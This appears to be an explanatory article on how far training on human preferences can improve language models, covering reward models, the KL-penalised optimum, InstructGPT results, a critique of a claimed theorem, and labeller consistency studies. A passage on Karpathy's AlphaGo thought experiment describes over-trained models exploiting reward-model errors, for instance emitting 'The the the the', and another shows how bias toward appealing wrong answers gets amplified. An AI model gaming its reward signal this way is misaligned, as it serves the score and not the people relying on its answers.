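# How far human feedback can improve a language model, and what reasoning and calculation modules add

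## What does training on human feedback do to a language model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers show people pairs of answers, record which one they prefer, and adjust the model to write more answers like the preferred ones. The method played a large part in turning the text predictors of 2020 into the chat assistants that followed. A common argument is that training on judgements can improve a model only as far as the judges can tell good answers from bad, so any further gain has to come from something else, such as a calculator, a solver or a separate reasoning component. Whether that is right depends largely on what the training does to the model, which can be described with a little mathematics.

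### From text predictor to reward model

A language model is a neural network that computes the probability of each possible next word or word-piece (a token) in a text. Running it repeatedly produces writing. Developers first train it only to predict the next token in a very large collection of text, mostly from the web. The result, called a base model, contains a great deal of knowledge, but its output reflects the mix of text it was trained on, including the errors. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. Developers want the model to represent how common the misconception is, but not to assert it in half of its answers.

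Developers usually start correcting a language model by fine-tuning it on demonstrations. People write good answers to sample prompts, and developers continue the training on those answers. The model quickly picks up the format and manner of an assistant, but it is still being trained to reproduce text. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that this objective doesn't distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice of synonym, and that it pushes the model to imitate poor demonstrations along with good ones. Good demonstrations are also expensive. People often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, and the rest of the method relies on this.

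Next, people called labellers see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. In an example that Liu and colleagues take from a public dataset, the prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answered Jacob Zuma. The labeller chose another model's answer, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political offices change hands. One choice carries very little information, but many thousands are enough to fit a reward model, a second network that scores any answer, including ones no person has read.

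The link between choices and scores is a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model. Each answer has a number r, its reward, and the probability that a labeller prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If A and B have equal rewards, the labeller picks A half the time. If A's reward is higher by 1, the labeller picks A about 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, about 88%. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so adding the same number to every reward changes nothing. This difference reflects how consistently people choose A over B, not how much better A is, so it is large even when nearly everyone prefers A only slightly. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a pairwise choice can hide how strong the preference was.

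To build the reward model, developers usually take the model they have already fine-tuned on demonstrations and replace the layer that outputs next-token probabilities with one that outputs a single number. They then adjust the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula, which means minimising the loss −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over all pairs. A correctly ordered pair with a gap of 2 adds about 0.13 to the loss, while the same gap in the wrong order adds about 2.13, so large mistakes drive most of the correction. The resulting model outputs a training score, an estimate of how good labellers would think an answer is (its judged quality). How good the answer really is (its true quality) affects the score only to the extent that it influenced the labellers' choices.

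### What the optimisation does to the probabilities

In reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the network so that high-scoring answers become more probable. OpenAI used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which keeps each adjustment small. The updates don't require a person to read these answers, because human judgement reaches the language model through the reward model.

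Maximising the reward alone would wreck the model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the optimum would then be to produce the single highest-scoring answer every time, and that this would happen even with a reward that captured people's preferences perfectly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Writing p₀ for the starting probabilities and p for the new ones, they maximise

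average reward under p − (1/β) · KL(p ‖ p₀).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(p/p₀) over answers drawn from the new model. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part. The number β is the optimisation pressure: a large β makes distance cheap and lets the reward dominate. (Papers usually put β in front of the penalty instead, so their β is one over the β in this formula.)

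The problem has an exact solution. For each answer y,

p(y) = p₀(y) · exp(β · r(y)) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. In words, the new probability is proportional to the old probability times the exponential of β times the reward. The proof is brief, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) writes it out. Call the right-hand side q. Some rearranging turns the quantity to maximise into (log Z − KL(p ‖ q)) / β. Z does not depend on p, and a KL divergence is never below zero, so the best available choice is p = q. Korbak and colleagues read this as Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior, the reward as the evidence and the tuned model as the posterior.

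Suppose a prompt has just three possible answers.

| Answer | Starting probability | Reward | Weight at β = 1 | New probability at β = 1 | New probability at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.74 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

The weights add up to 2.15, and dividing each by that sum gives the new probabilities. At β = 1, the average reward rises from 0.5 to about 1.06. C's probability more than triples but is still lower than B's, because B's was three times as high to begin with. C becomes more probable than B only when β exceeds about 1.1 (the natural logarithm of 3), and the model concentrates further on C as β increases.

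Suppose we add a fourth answer, D, with a reward of 10 and a starting probability of zero. The formula reweights the starting model's probabilities, and zero times anything is zero, so D never appears, however large β is. This case is idealised, because real language models give hardly any text a probability of exactly zero, but a very small probability is realistic. At β = 1, an answer with a reward of 2 and a starting probability of one in a million ends up at about 3.4 in a million.

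The starting model p₀ is normally one that developers have already fine-tuned on demonstrations, rather than the base model, so imitation may already have made some answers likely enough for the reweighting to promote. The formula also describes an ideal optimum, q, which the real model only approximates, because training adjusts one finite network on a sample of prompts and a change that helps on one prompt also affects others. Korbak and colleagues similarly distinguish aiming at the wrong distribution from failing to reach the right one.

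Solving the same formula for the reward gives r(y) = (1/β) · log(p(y)/p₀(y)) plus a constant for each prompt, which cancels because Bradley–Terry uses only differences in reward. Rafailov and colleagues used this to fit the language model directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. In their tests, on models of up to 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), this direct preference optimisation matched or beat PPO on summaries and short dialogue. The method is much simpler, but it depends just as much on labellers because it optimises the same objective and learns from the same choices.

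### Summaries in 2020, instructions in 2022

OpenAI gave the method its first convincing demonstration on summarisation. Stiennon and colleagues selected 123,169 posts from the forum site Reddit whose authors had added a short summary, and fine-tuned models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters on those summaries. They then collected 64,832 comparisons from labellers whom they had trained and whose choices they kept checking against their own. People preferred the summaries of the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to those by the posts' authors 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that was fine-tuned only on human-written summaries. The 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model also summarised news articles almost as well as a model of the same size fine-tuned on news.

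Part of the gain came from length, since the feedback models wrote longer summaries and labellers tended to prefer them. After a correction for length, the 6.7-billion-parameter model still won about 65% of its comparisons, roughly five points fewer than before. The comparisons took thousands of hours of labelling, and the researchers could not afford a control that spent the same effort on high-quality demonstrations. The gap between 61% and 43% therefore shows the effect of a large investment in feedback, but not how much of it came from having labellers compare summaries rather than write them.

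Two years later Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the same method to whatever users asked for. They started from GPT-3, OpenAI's base model, in sizes up to 175 billion parameters, and used a screening test to choose about 40 contractors as labellers. The demonstrations covered about 13,000 prompts. The labellers also ranked four to nine answers to each of another 33,000 prompts, which was efficient because a ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons. The researchers then ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. OpenAI called the resulting models InstructGPT.

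Labellers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When InstructGPT also had 175 billion parameters, they preferred its answers 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples of good behaviour. A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, yet this one closed part of the gap, so some of the effect of feedback was to make behaviour GPT-3 could already produce the default. The result for the smaller model also suggests this, since it is unlikely to have known more than GPT-3. Labellers more likely preferred its answers because it did what the user had asked.

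These percentages come from human judges, who were mostly the same people whose choices had trained the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues also tested labellers who had contributed no training data, and they preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should stick to a supplied text, the rate of invented material dropped from 41% to 21%. InstructGPT scored lower than GPT-3 on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation, but the researchers recovered much of the loss by mixing ordinary text prediction back into the training.

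### Preference training in late 2026

Most current models write a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before the final answer. Many also issue tool calls, which are pieces of text that cause an outside program to run and return a result. Much of their training relies on an automatic checker, a program that marks an answer right or wrong, for instance by running tests on code or verifying a formal proof.

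Preference training now shares the last part of the process with these newer methods. In a December lecture, *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) divides the making of a model into pre-training on web text, a middle stage that blends into fine-tuning on worked chains of thought, and reinforcement learning. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes fine-tuning, then imitation of a larger model, then reinforcement learning based on reward-model scores, checkers' verdicts and success at tasks. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) lists four stages after pre-training, none of them named for preferences. Lambert reproduces estimates that everything after pre-training, including reinforcement learning, grew from 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing power in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026, though the figures do not show how much of that is preference training.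 Preference training also no longer requires new human judgements. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe, runs its RLHF stage against an existing public reward model and collects no new labels, but Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 still lists preference selection among the jobs the company pays people to do. Lambert finds it unclear whether a true base model, one with hardly any chain-of-thought ability, still exists, because the middle stage already contains so much written-out reasoning.

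## Why would labellers' judgement set a ceiling?

Preference training makes a language model more likely to write the answers people choose. When people choose badly, the model becomes more likely to write bad answers, and more comparisons by the same people won't reveal the mistake. The argument for a ceiling starts from this problem and depends on distinguishing between true quality, judged quality and the training score.

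Labellers' mistakes separate judged quality from true quality, as when they approve an invalid proof or medical advice that won't help the patient. The reward model's mistakes separate the training score from judged quality, and they can occur even when every labeller is right. Liu and colleagues write u for the true utility, which nobody observes, and r̂ for the learned reward, so the gap between the two contains both sorts of mistake. The ceiling argument is about labellers' mistakes only:

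1. During preference training, everything the model learns about which answers are better comes from the training score.
2. The reward model learns that score from labellers' choices, so true quality affects the score only where it affected the choices.
3. On some questions labellers can't tell the better answer from the worse, or most of them prefer the worse one.
4. On those questions, therefore, preference training can't reliably improve the model's answers, and more labels or a larger model won't help.

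This limit is the judgement ceiling. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical review of the method, gives an early version of the argument: the tuned model "can only be as good (or bad) as the reward signal". *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) classes people's inability to evaluate hard tasks well as a fundamental problem with the method rather than a tractable one. How often labellers fail in this way is an empirical question. Whether a model learns about quality only from labellers is open to dispute, since it starts preference training with what it has already learned from text.

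The argument matters for answers that are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks of them, such as a long proof or a diagnosis. It doesn't apply when the goal is approval. If the labellers are a fair sample of the audience, a joke they find funny is a good joke, so judged quality can't differ from true quality.

### Imitating people and being judged by them

An older argument about imitation sounds similar. Training a model to reproduce human behaviour doesn't reward it for doing better than the people it copies, because any departure from what they did counts as an error, even an improvement. In 2017 Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues warned in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that expert data might cap the performance of systems trained on it. Their program, AlphaGo Zero, learned Go by playing against itself, starting from random moves. For comparison, they trained a second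 network of the same design to predict expert players' moves. This network predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within the first 24 hours of training. Past some point, then, resembling the experts more closely did not mean playing better.

Training a model on labellers' judgements limits it less than training it to copy their writing. A person who would struggle to write a good poem about paperclips can often pick out the best of several. Suppose a labeller could write a poem worth 5 out of 10 but can recognise an 8, and the model's attempts range from 3 to 8. Training on that labeller's choices moves the model toward the 8s, which are better than anything the labeller could write. The judgement ceiling therefore depends on how good a poem labellers can recognise, not how good a poem they can write. How close the model gets to that ceiling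 also depends on the base-model limit, because a labeller can only choose an 8 if the model produces one.

What labellers can recognise depends in turn on what they see. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, contrast "prejudgement", where an expert rates an action before anyone knows how it turned out, with grounded feedback, which is based on the action's consequences. An expert who rates a cake recipe after reading it is prejudging, while someone who eats the cake and reports whether it was tasty is giving grounded feedback, although this too is a human opinion. Silver and Sutton hold that prejudgement usually leads to "an impenetrable ceiling", because the system can't discover strategies that its raters undervalue. They argue this from examples and don't measure where any such ceiling lies. Their distinction is still useful because it ties the limit to the information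 behind a judgement. A labeller who judges a program poorly from its source code may judge it well after seeing what it did when it ran.

### AlphaGo trained on opinions

The best-known illustration of the ceiling argument is in *RLHF is just barely RL* (2024), a post by Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI. The original AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, improved by playing games and receiving a reward for winning. Karpathy imagined training it the way developers train chat assistants. People would compare two board positions and say which they liked better. After perhaps 100,000 comparisons, a reward model would learn to imitate their impressions, and AlphaGo would learn to play moves that led to positions the reward model scored highly.

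Karpathy thought this would fail for two reasons. People's impressions of a position could be misleading, since what counts is who goes on to win. The second problem, which he considered much worse, was that the program would soon find odd positions, unlike any in the comparisons, that the reward model scored very highly. He reported that the same thing happens with language models. After too much training, they may answer many prompts with strings like "The the the the" because the reward model scores them highly.

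Labellers' judgement sets a ceiling because some answers give them a misleading impression, and even a reward model that predicted every labeller perfectly would still reward those answers. A high score for "The the the the" is instead an error in the reward model, since no labeller thinks it is a good answer. Developers can add such cases to the reward model's training data, though Karpathy expected new ones to keep turning up.

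AlphaGo's 4–1 win over the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 suggests how misleading impressions of a Go position can be. In the second game, AlphaGo's evaluation put it ahead from the midway point, while professional commentators could not tell who was winning. Most professionals would not have considered its 37th move in that game. If DeepMind had asked them to compare the position after move 37 with the position after a conventional move, many might well have picked the conventional one, and the program would have learned to avoid a good move.

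AlphaGo, however, first learned to predict the moves of human experts, and only then improved by playing against itself. AlphaGo Master, a later version that also used human data, beat leading professionals 60–0 in online games. Starting from human examples therefore didn't keep these programs at a human level once the reward came from winning. It may still have weakened their play, since AlphaGo Zero, which used much the same algorithm without any human data, beat Master by 89 games to 11.

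Nobody trained the opinion-based AlphaGo, so the example is an intuition, though one with good circumstantial support. Go is also unusually well suited to training on actual rewards, because its rules determine who won. Karpathy asked what the equivalent reward would be for summarising an article, and wrote that nobody had yet convincingly trained a language model on actual rewards in an open domain at scale. Sixteen months later, in a passage that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted, Karpathy described training on automatic checks, such as those for mathematics and code puzzles, as a major new stage in building language models.

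### Random error and systematic error

Labellers can make mistakes without setting a ceiling, because a majority vote can correct mistakes that are independent. If each labeller independently picks the better of two answers 70% of the time, a majority of 25 is right about 98% of the time. But if 60% of all labellers favour the worse answer, perhaps because it contains a popular misconception, a majority of 25 chosen at random picks the worse answer about 85% of the time, and a larger panel does so even more often.

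| Number of labellers | Majority right, if each is right 70% of the time | Majority wrong, if 60% favour the worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 60% |
| 5 | 84% | 68% |
| 25 | 98% | 85% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 98% |

Both columns follow from the fact that a larger sample gives a better estimate of what labellers in general would choose, which may not be the right answer. The calculation also holds only if the labellers judge independently. If 25 labellers all looked up the answer on the same web page, their votes would be worth little more than one.

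Developers rarely collect 25 votes on one pair, but a reward model fitted to many similar pairs does some of the same averaging. Suppose careful labellers would choose answer A over answer B 90% of the time, but inattention and misclicks flip a random quarter of all labels. The recorded share for A falls to 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap in reward shrinks from about 2.2 to 0.85, but A still scores higher, as it would at any flip rate below one half.

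Several results support this. For a method that learns from comparisons alone, *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) proves that independent flips with probability ε multiply the expected update by 1 − 2ε. A flip rate of one quarter therefore halves the expected update without changing its direction. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) guarantees robustness to random flips, again at rates below one half, for a particular class of training losses. In an experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found that a reward model trained with a quarter of its labels randomly corrupted remained competitive with one trained on clean labels. It scored 0.804 on one benchmark and 0.655 on another. With entirely random labels, the scores fell to 0.532 and 0.452, about what guessing would give. Accuracy fell most on reasoning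 and difficult chat questions, so random error does do harm, but more clean labels can compensate for it.

Systematic labelling errors push the model in a particular direction. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* considers labellers who sometimes pick whichever item they saw first, and shows that this habit adds a new term to the update, whereas flips only shrink the existing one. Developers can cancel this bias by shuffling the order, but shuffling doesn't remove a preference for confident prose, because the confidence is part of the answer. If the worse answer wins 60% of comparisons, the odds in its favour are 1.5 to 1. When the model starts out equally likely to write either answer, the exact solution raises those odds to the power β, the optimisation pressure. The worse answer then has a probability of 60% at β = 1 and 88% at β = 5. Most papers put β in front of the penalty, so they would write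 this 5 as 0.2. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) analyses this kind of amplification more generally.

Not every consistent error does harm, though. *Beyond Binary Preferences* also tested systematic shifts in labellers' ratings, such as those from people who rate too generously, and accuracy barely changed. An error can lead the model to prefer the wrong answer only if it changes which answer is rated higher.

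### The Human-Bounded Intelligence theorem

Rodriguez Dominguez (2026), in *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck*, tries to turn the ceiling argument into a theorem. Each question X has a correct answer or verdict Y\* = f\*(X), where the rule f\* is unknown. People supply a signal S, such as a label, ranking or demonstration, which depends on X and Y\* with some randomness. A model f has a true risk R\*(f), which is its average loss measured against Y\*, and a human risk R_H(f), which is its average loss measured against S. Its excess risk is its true risk minus the lowest true risk among the available models.

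The theorem rests on three main assumptions. Human-dominated supervision means that all the information about Y\* available in training passes through S. Successful optimisation means that, as the data grow, the trained model's human risk approaches the lowest possible value. Strict separation means that every model with the lowest human risk has an excess risk of at least γ, where γ > 0. Under these assumptions, the trained model's excess risk never settles below γ, however much data it receives. Rodriguez Dominguez calls this limit Human-Bounded Intelligence.

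The proof is short. Successful optimisation means that the trained models approach a model with the lowest human risk, and strict separation means that any such model has an excess risk of at least γ. Technical conditions ensure that the true risk can't suddenly drop in the limit, so the result follows.

Strict separation is almost the same as the theorem's conclusion. It amounts to assuming that whatever pleases people most is worse than the best available model, and the theorem's conclusion is that training a model to please people leaves it worse than the best one available. Anyone who doubts the ceiling doubts this assumption, and the theorem gives no way to check it for real labellers or to estimate γ.

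The proof also never uses the assumption that supervision is human-dominated. The result would also hold for an automatic checker with a bug, or any other target whose optimum differs from the true one. This theorem is about optimising the wrong objective, although the paper describes its limit as one of information.

The paper also shouldn't count annotation noise as part of the floor, at least in its own illustration. It claims that the floor is the sum of this noise, distorted preferences and "semantic compression", which occurs when different truths lead people to give the same signal. But the illustration adds random errors that average zero to the true value, and scores predictions by squared error. The best prediction of S is then its average for each question, in which the errors cancel out. With unlimited data, only the distortion and the compression remain.

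### The data-processing version

Rodriguez Dominguez gives six versions of the result, in different branches of mathematics. The one from information theory comes closest to the intuition that a model can't learn what its judges never conveyed. It uses mutual information, written I(A; B), which is the number of bits that knowing A tells you about B. Let Θ stand for the trained model's parameters. If the truth reaches the parameters only through the human signal, the data-processing inequality says that

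I(Y\*; Θ) ≤ I(Y\*; S).

Processing a signal can lose information about its source but can't create any. The paper combines this with rate–distortion theory, which gives the smallest number of bits, R(D), needed to reproduce Y\* with an average error of D. To reach that error, the parameters must contain at least R(D) bits about Y\*. They can't contain more than S provides, so the error can't fall below a certain level.

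The data-processing inequality is sound, but the step that connects it to the error isn't, because a model answers from both its parameters and the question. Suppose X is a whole number picked at random and Y\* is whether it is even. A short program can answer every such question correctly. That step implies that error-free answers require I(Y\*; Θ) to be a full bit, but it is zero, because the program gets the information about whether each number is even from the question and contains none of it beforehand.

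The mistake is easy to see when labels are wrong at random 20% of the time. For yes/no questions with both answers equally common, each label carries about 0.28 bits of information about the correct answer, and the paper's inequality implies that the error rate can't fall below 20%. Yet a learner choosing between "even", "odd" and a few other rules needs only a modest number of these labels to find the right rule, and then it makes no errors. The argument can be repaired by measuring how much information the labels carry about the rule f\* rather than about one answer. But that information usually grows with the number of labels, so the error rate has a permanent floor only where two different rules would produce the same labels.

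### A bias that costs nothing

The version about RLHF itself fails as written. It splits the utility that people assign to a policy (a way of answering) into the true utility plus a bias. According to the paper's Theorem 7, whenever the bias varies between policies, the policy people like best must have lower true utility than the best one.

Suppose a model gives a correct answer with probability p and a wrong one otherwise. Its true utility is p, and people add a bias of p because they also like the style of the correct answer. The bias varies from policy to policy, as the theorem requires. The true utility and the total, 2p, are both highest at p = 1, so the bias doesn't change which policy is best. The error in the proof is the inference "by symmetry" that the policy maximising the true utility and the policy maximising the total have equal bias, and from there that the bias is constant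 everywhere. The situation isn't symmetrical, because the two policies maximise different quantities.

A bias does damage here only if it favours some worse policy over the best one by more than the difference in their true utility. If labellers like confident answers and correct answers tend to be more confident, the bias may even help. The ceiling argument therefore needs evidence that labellers' biases favour wrong answers on a particular kind of question, not just that labellers have biases.

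### What the experiments measured

Rodriguez Dominguez also claims that an independent signal, such as the result of running a program, lowers the floor on error, and removes it if the signal determines the right answer. If the extra signal contains information about Y\* that the human signal lacks, the two together contain more than the human signal alone. But a learner still has to use that information, and the floor can fall without the error itself falling. The experiments test how well a human-only score and a hybrid score, which mixes in an additional signal, rank pairs of answers. They don't train a language model on either score.

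The main experiment used a public set of human preferences, with 1,000 pairs for training and 300 for testing. Three small reward models trained on the human choices ranked 39.9%, 43.3% and 44.1% of the test pairs correctly. The best hybrids reached 45.8%, 44.0% and 46.5%. Random guessing would get 50%. All the results in the paper's tables for these human preferences are below 50%, including those for 16,000 training pairs. On 300 pairs, 39.9% is about three and a half standard errors below chance, and reversing that model's choices would have beaten every hybrid. This looks like a fault in the set-up, and it isn't evidence of a limit on human judgement.

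Other details support the same conclusion. Flipping 40% of the human labels lowered the smallest model's accuracy by only one percentage point, from 39.9% to 38.9%, which suggests that it had learned little from the labels. Human-only accuracy rose for all three models when the training set grew from 2,000 to 16,000 pairs, in one case from 34.9% to 45.7%, so the results don't show a floor on error either. The paper reports that the hybrid "matches or exceeds" human-only performance across scales, but the hybrid did slightly worse in 4 of the 12 comparisons. Its additional signal was the probability that a small language model assigned to each answer, and the paper itself states that model-generated signals add no fundamentally new information about the truth.

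On an artificial task with a known reward, accuracy was between 49.3% and 51.3% for every mix of signals. The measured distortion rose steadily with the weight on the human signal, but none of the mixtures could rank the answers.

The most striking result comes from a circular test on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each test pair contained one solution with a correct final answer and one with an incorrect final answer, and the task was to prefer the correct one. The additional signal was 1 if a solution's final answer matched the answer key and 0 if it didn't, so the experiment supplied the information it was testing for. The human-only score ranked 69.6% of pairs correctly, an equal mixture of that score and the signal 98.3%, and the signal alone 100%.

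On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the additional signal recorded whether each program passed its tests. On its own, this signal again ranked every pair correctly, but adding it to human feedback brought no improvement: the hybrid scored 48.1%, the same as human feedback alone. Rodriguez Dominguez attributes this to the rescaling of the two signals before mixing. If the rescaling happened within each pair, the signals would cancel whenever they disagreed, and counting those ties as failures would give exactly 48.1%.

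### Two worlds with the same labels

Two of the six versions, one from causal inference and one from category theory, contain a sound idea. If people would give exactly the same signals under two different truths, we can't tell from those signals which is the case. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B. In one world, A is correct and 60% of labellers prefer it. In another, B is correct, but 60% of labellers still prefer A because it reads better. A million comparisons would look the same in both worlds. A method that learns only from the comparisons must treat the two worlds alike, so if it settles on A, it will be wrong in the second.

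Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, sets out to prove a limit using two such worlds that differ only on a fraction α of prompts, where feedback is biased. With n labels, any learner must lose at least (γ/4) · exp(−nακ) in one of the worlds. γ is the loss from acting on the wrong world, and κ increases with ε, which measures how far the labels are from an even split. The bound shrinks as labels accumulate. If feedback is biased on 5% of prompts and labels there split 60–40, 1,000 labels reduce the bound to less than 2% of its initial value, so the limit comes from having too few labels.

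However, the bound doesn't match the set-up as Gaikwad words it. Labels favour the better action with probability ½ + ε in one world and ½ − ε in the other, and the better action differs between the worlds. If there are only two actions, the labels therefore favour the same one by the same margin in both worlds. The labels then have the same distribution in both, so collecting more of them wouldn't reduce the loss.

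*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) describes a given kind of feedback as compatible with a set of possible reward functions. Several may remain even with infinite data, and if they differ on the task at hand, some worst-case error is unavoidable. Adding a second kind of feedback leaves only the reward functions compatible with both, so this error can shrink.

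The ceiling argument holds when a model can learn which answers are better only through its judges, and the judges would choose the same way whichever answer were better. Their choices then can't teach the model the difference. These conditions can hold for one question and not the next, so they don't imply a single level of ability at which preference training stops. The argument also fails if another source of information shows which answer is better. If the two answers are programs, for example, running both on a case where their outputs differ may be enough.

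## How accurate and consistent are labellers?

Most questions that labellers judge have no answer key, so researchers can rarely measure accuracy directly. They usually measure agreement instead, which is how often two people pick the same answer from a pair, and would be 50% if both guessed.

### Agreement in the early datasets

Stiennon and colleagues dismissed the weakest labellers during their summarisation study, but two labellers still picked the same summary only 72% of the time. On one set of comparisons, the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, and labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues report 73% agreement among the labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data, and 77% among a second group who had not taken the screening test.

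Anthropic supervised its labellers more lightly, and chose crowdworkers by spot-checking their writing. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports about 63% agreement between these workers and Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic didn't expect the workers to do much fact-checking, and they often preferred answers with links that didn't work.

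The accuracy implied by these rates depends on how labellers' mistakes are related. If each labeller independently picks the better answer with probability a, two labellers agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². An agreement rate of 0.73 then gives a = 0.84 or a = 0.16. The lower value is also a solution because people who share a misconception agree as often as people who share the right answer.

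In the summarisation study, a single labeller matched the researchers' choice 72% of the time, and a majority of three matched it 77% of the time. This is close to the 78% expected if labellers and researchers were all equally accurate and erred independently. Much of the disagreement therefore looks like noise that extra votes remove, at least when labellers are judged against the researchers' choices.

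Agreement also varies greatly with the question. A common measure is Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared labellers on 14 text-labelling tasks from published studies. The average α was 0.61 for the seven tasks with the most agreement and 0.28 for the other seven.

### The same person, asked twice

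One person can change their mind about the same pair of answers, which can't be explained by different people wanting different things. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two chatbot answers to their own questions, one written with access to personal facts about them and one without. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 of the pairs again. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% where they had first called an answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, and a switch to "about the same" counted as a change, but the participants were judging which answer they themselves would like.

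Labellers can be individually consistent and still disagree with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), labellers rated how similar two answers were, and individual labellers gave stable ratings when they saw the same pair again in the opposite order. But agreement between labellers was low on whether the answers had similar meanings (α = 0.33) and higher on whether they had similar form (α = 0.61).

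Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for inconsistency in two public datasets of ratings from 0 to 100, PRISM (ratings of chatbot answers) and PluriHarms (ratings of how harmful a prompt is). They found pairs of very similar items rated by the same person, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. Overall, 20% of pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms were inconsistent. The median labeller's rate was 56% in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms. The overall PRISM rate is probably so far below the median because a few people had many consistent pairs.

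Some cases are extreme. One person rated the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and a chatbot's standard greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave the maximum harm rating to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and zero to much the same request in different words. Ghafouri and colleagues call the first case a non-attitude, a term from survey research, where people often answer questions they have no opinion on. They see the second as a preference the labeller formed on the spot in response to the wording.

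Dropping the most inconsistent labellers from PluriHarms changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The less consistent half of labellers rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average, so removing inconsistent labellers made the verdicts stricter.

This shows that the verdicts depend heavily on who is in the pool, but not that the stricter verdicts are more accurate. The scale may also produce part of the pattern, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, however carelessly they judge. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model, and Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out labellers with poor agreement didn't help theirs. Screening people in advance also looks unpromising, since demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency.

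Average preferences can be consistent even when individual labellers are not. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected preferences about advertising in chatbot answers and repeatedly split the labels into random halves. The two halves gave nearly the same overall preferences, with a reliability of about 0.97, where 1 is perfect. This doesn't show that the average is right, because any bias that labellers share would appear in both halves.

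### Swapped choices and flipped labels

In a psychology experiment, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter secretly handed them the other photograph. Most didn't notice, and many explained in detail why they had chosen it. Psychologists call this choice blindness. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested for it with 50 online workers, who each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers from Anthropic's dataset and explained half of their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the rejected answer as the worker's choice. In 91% of these 200 swaps, the worker didn't report a mistake. One worker had chosen an answer that traced Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. Shown the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, the worker praised it as "specific and accurate".

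Wu's 91% counts every swap where the worker didn't explicitly write that the displayed answer was not the one they had picked. Some workers' explanations nevertheless described their original choice, and 40% of the workers showed some awareness of the swaps. The 91% is not an error rate for labels, because the workers had chosen with both answers in view before the swap. The experiment is better evidence that labellers' written reasons are a poor guide to why they chose an answer, and that labellers won't reliably catch a recording error. A more direct sign of noisy labels is that Wu's workers agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time.

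Wu then measured how mislabelling affects reward models. The models were trained on 160,800 of Anthropic's comparisons, with up to half of the labels flipped at random, and tested on 8,552 unaltered pairs. The average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers halved when 16% of labels were flipped for a model with 86 million parameters, and when 33% were flipped for one with 2 billion. The usual measure, the share of test pairs that the reward model orders correctly, fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of labels were flipped, and the smaller model still ordered more than 61% of pairs correctly when 30% were.

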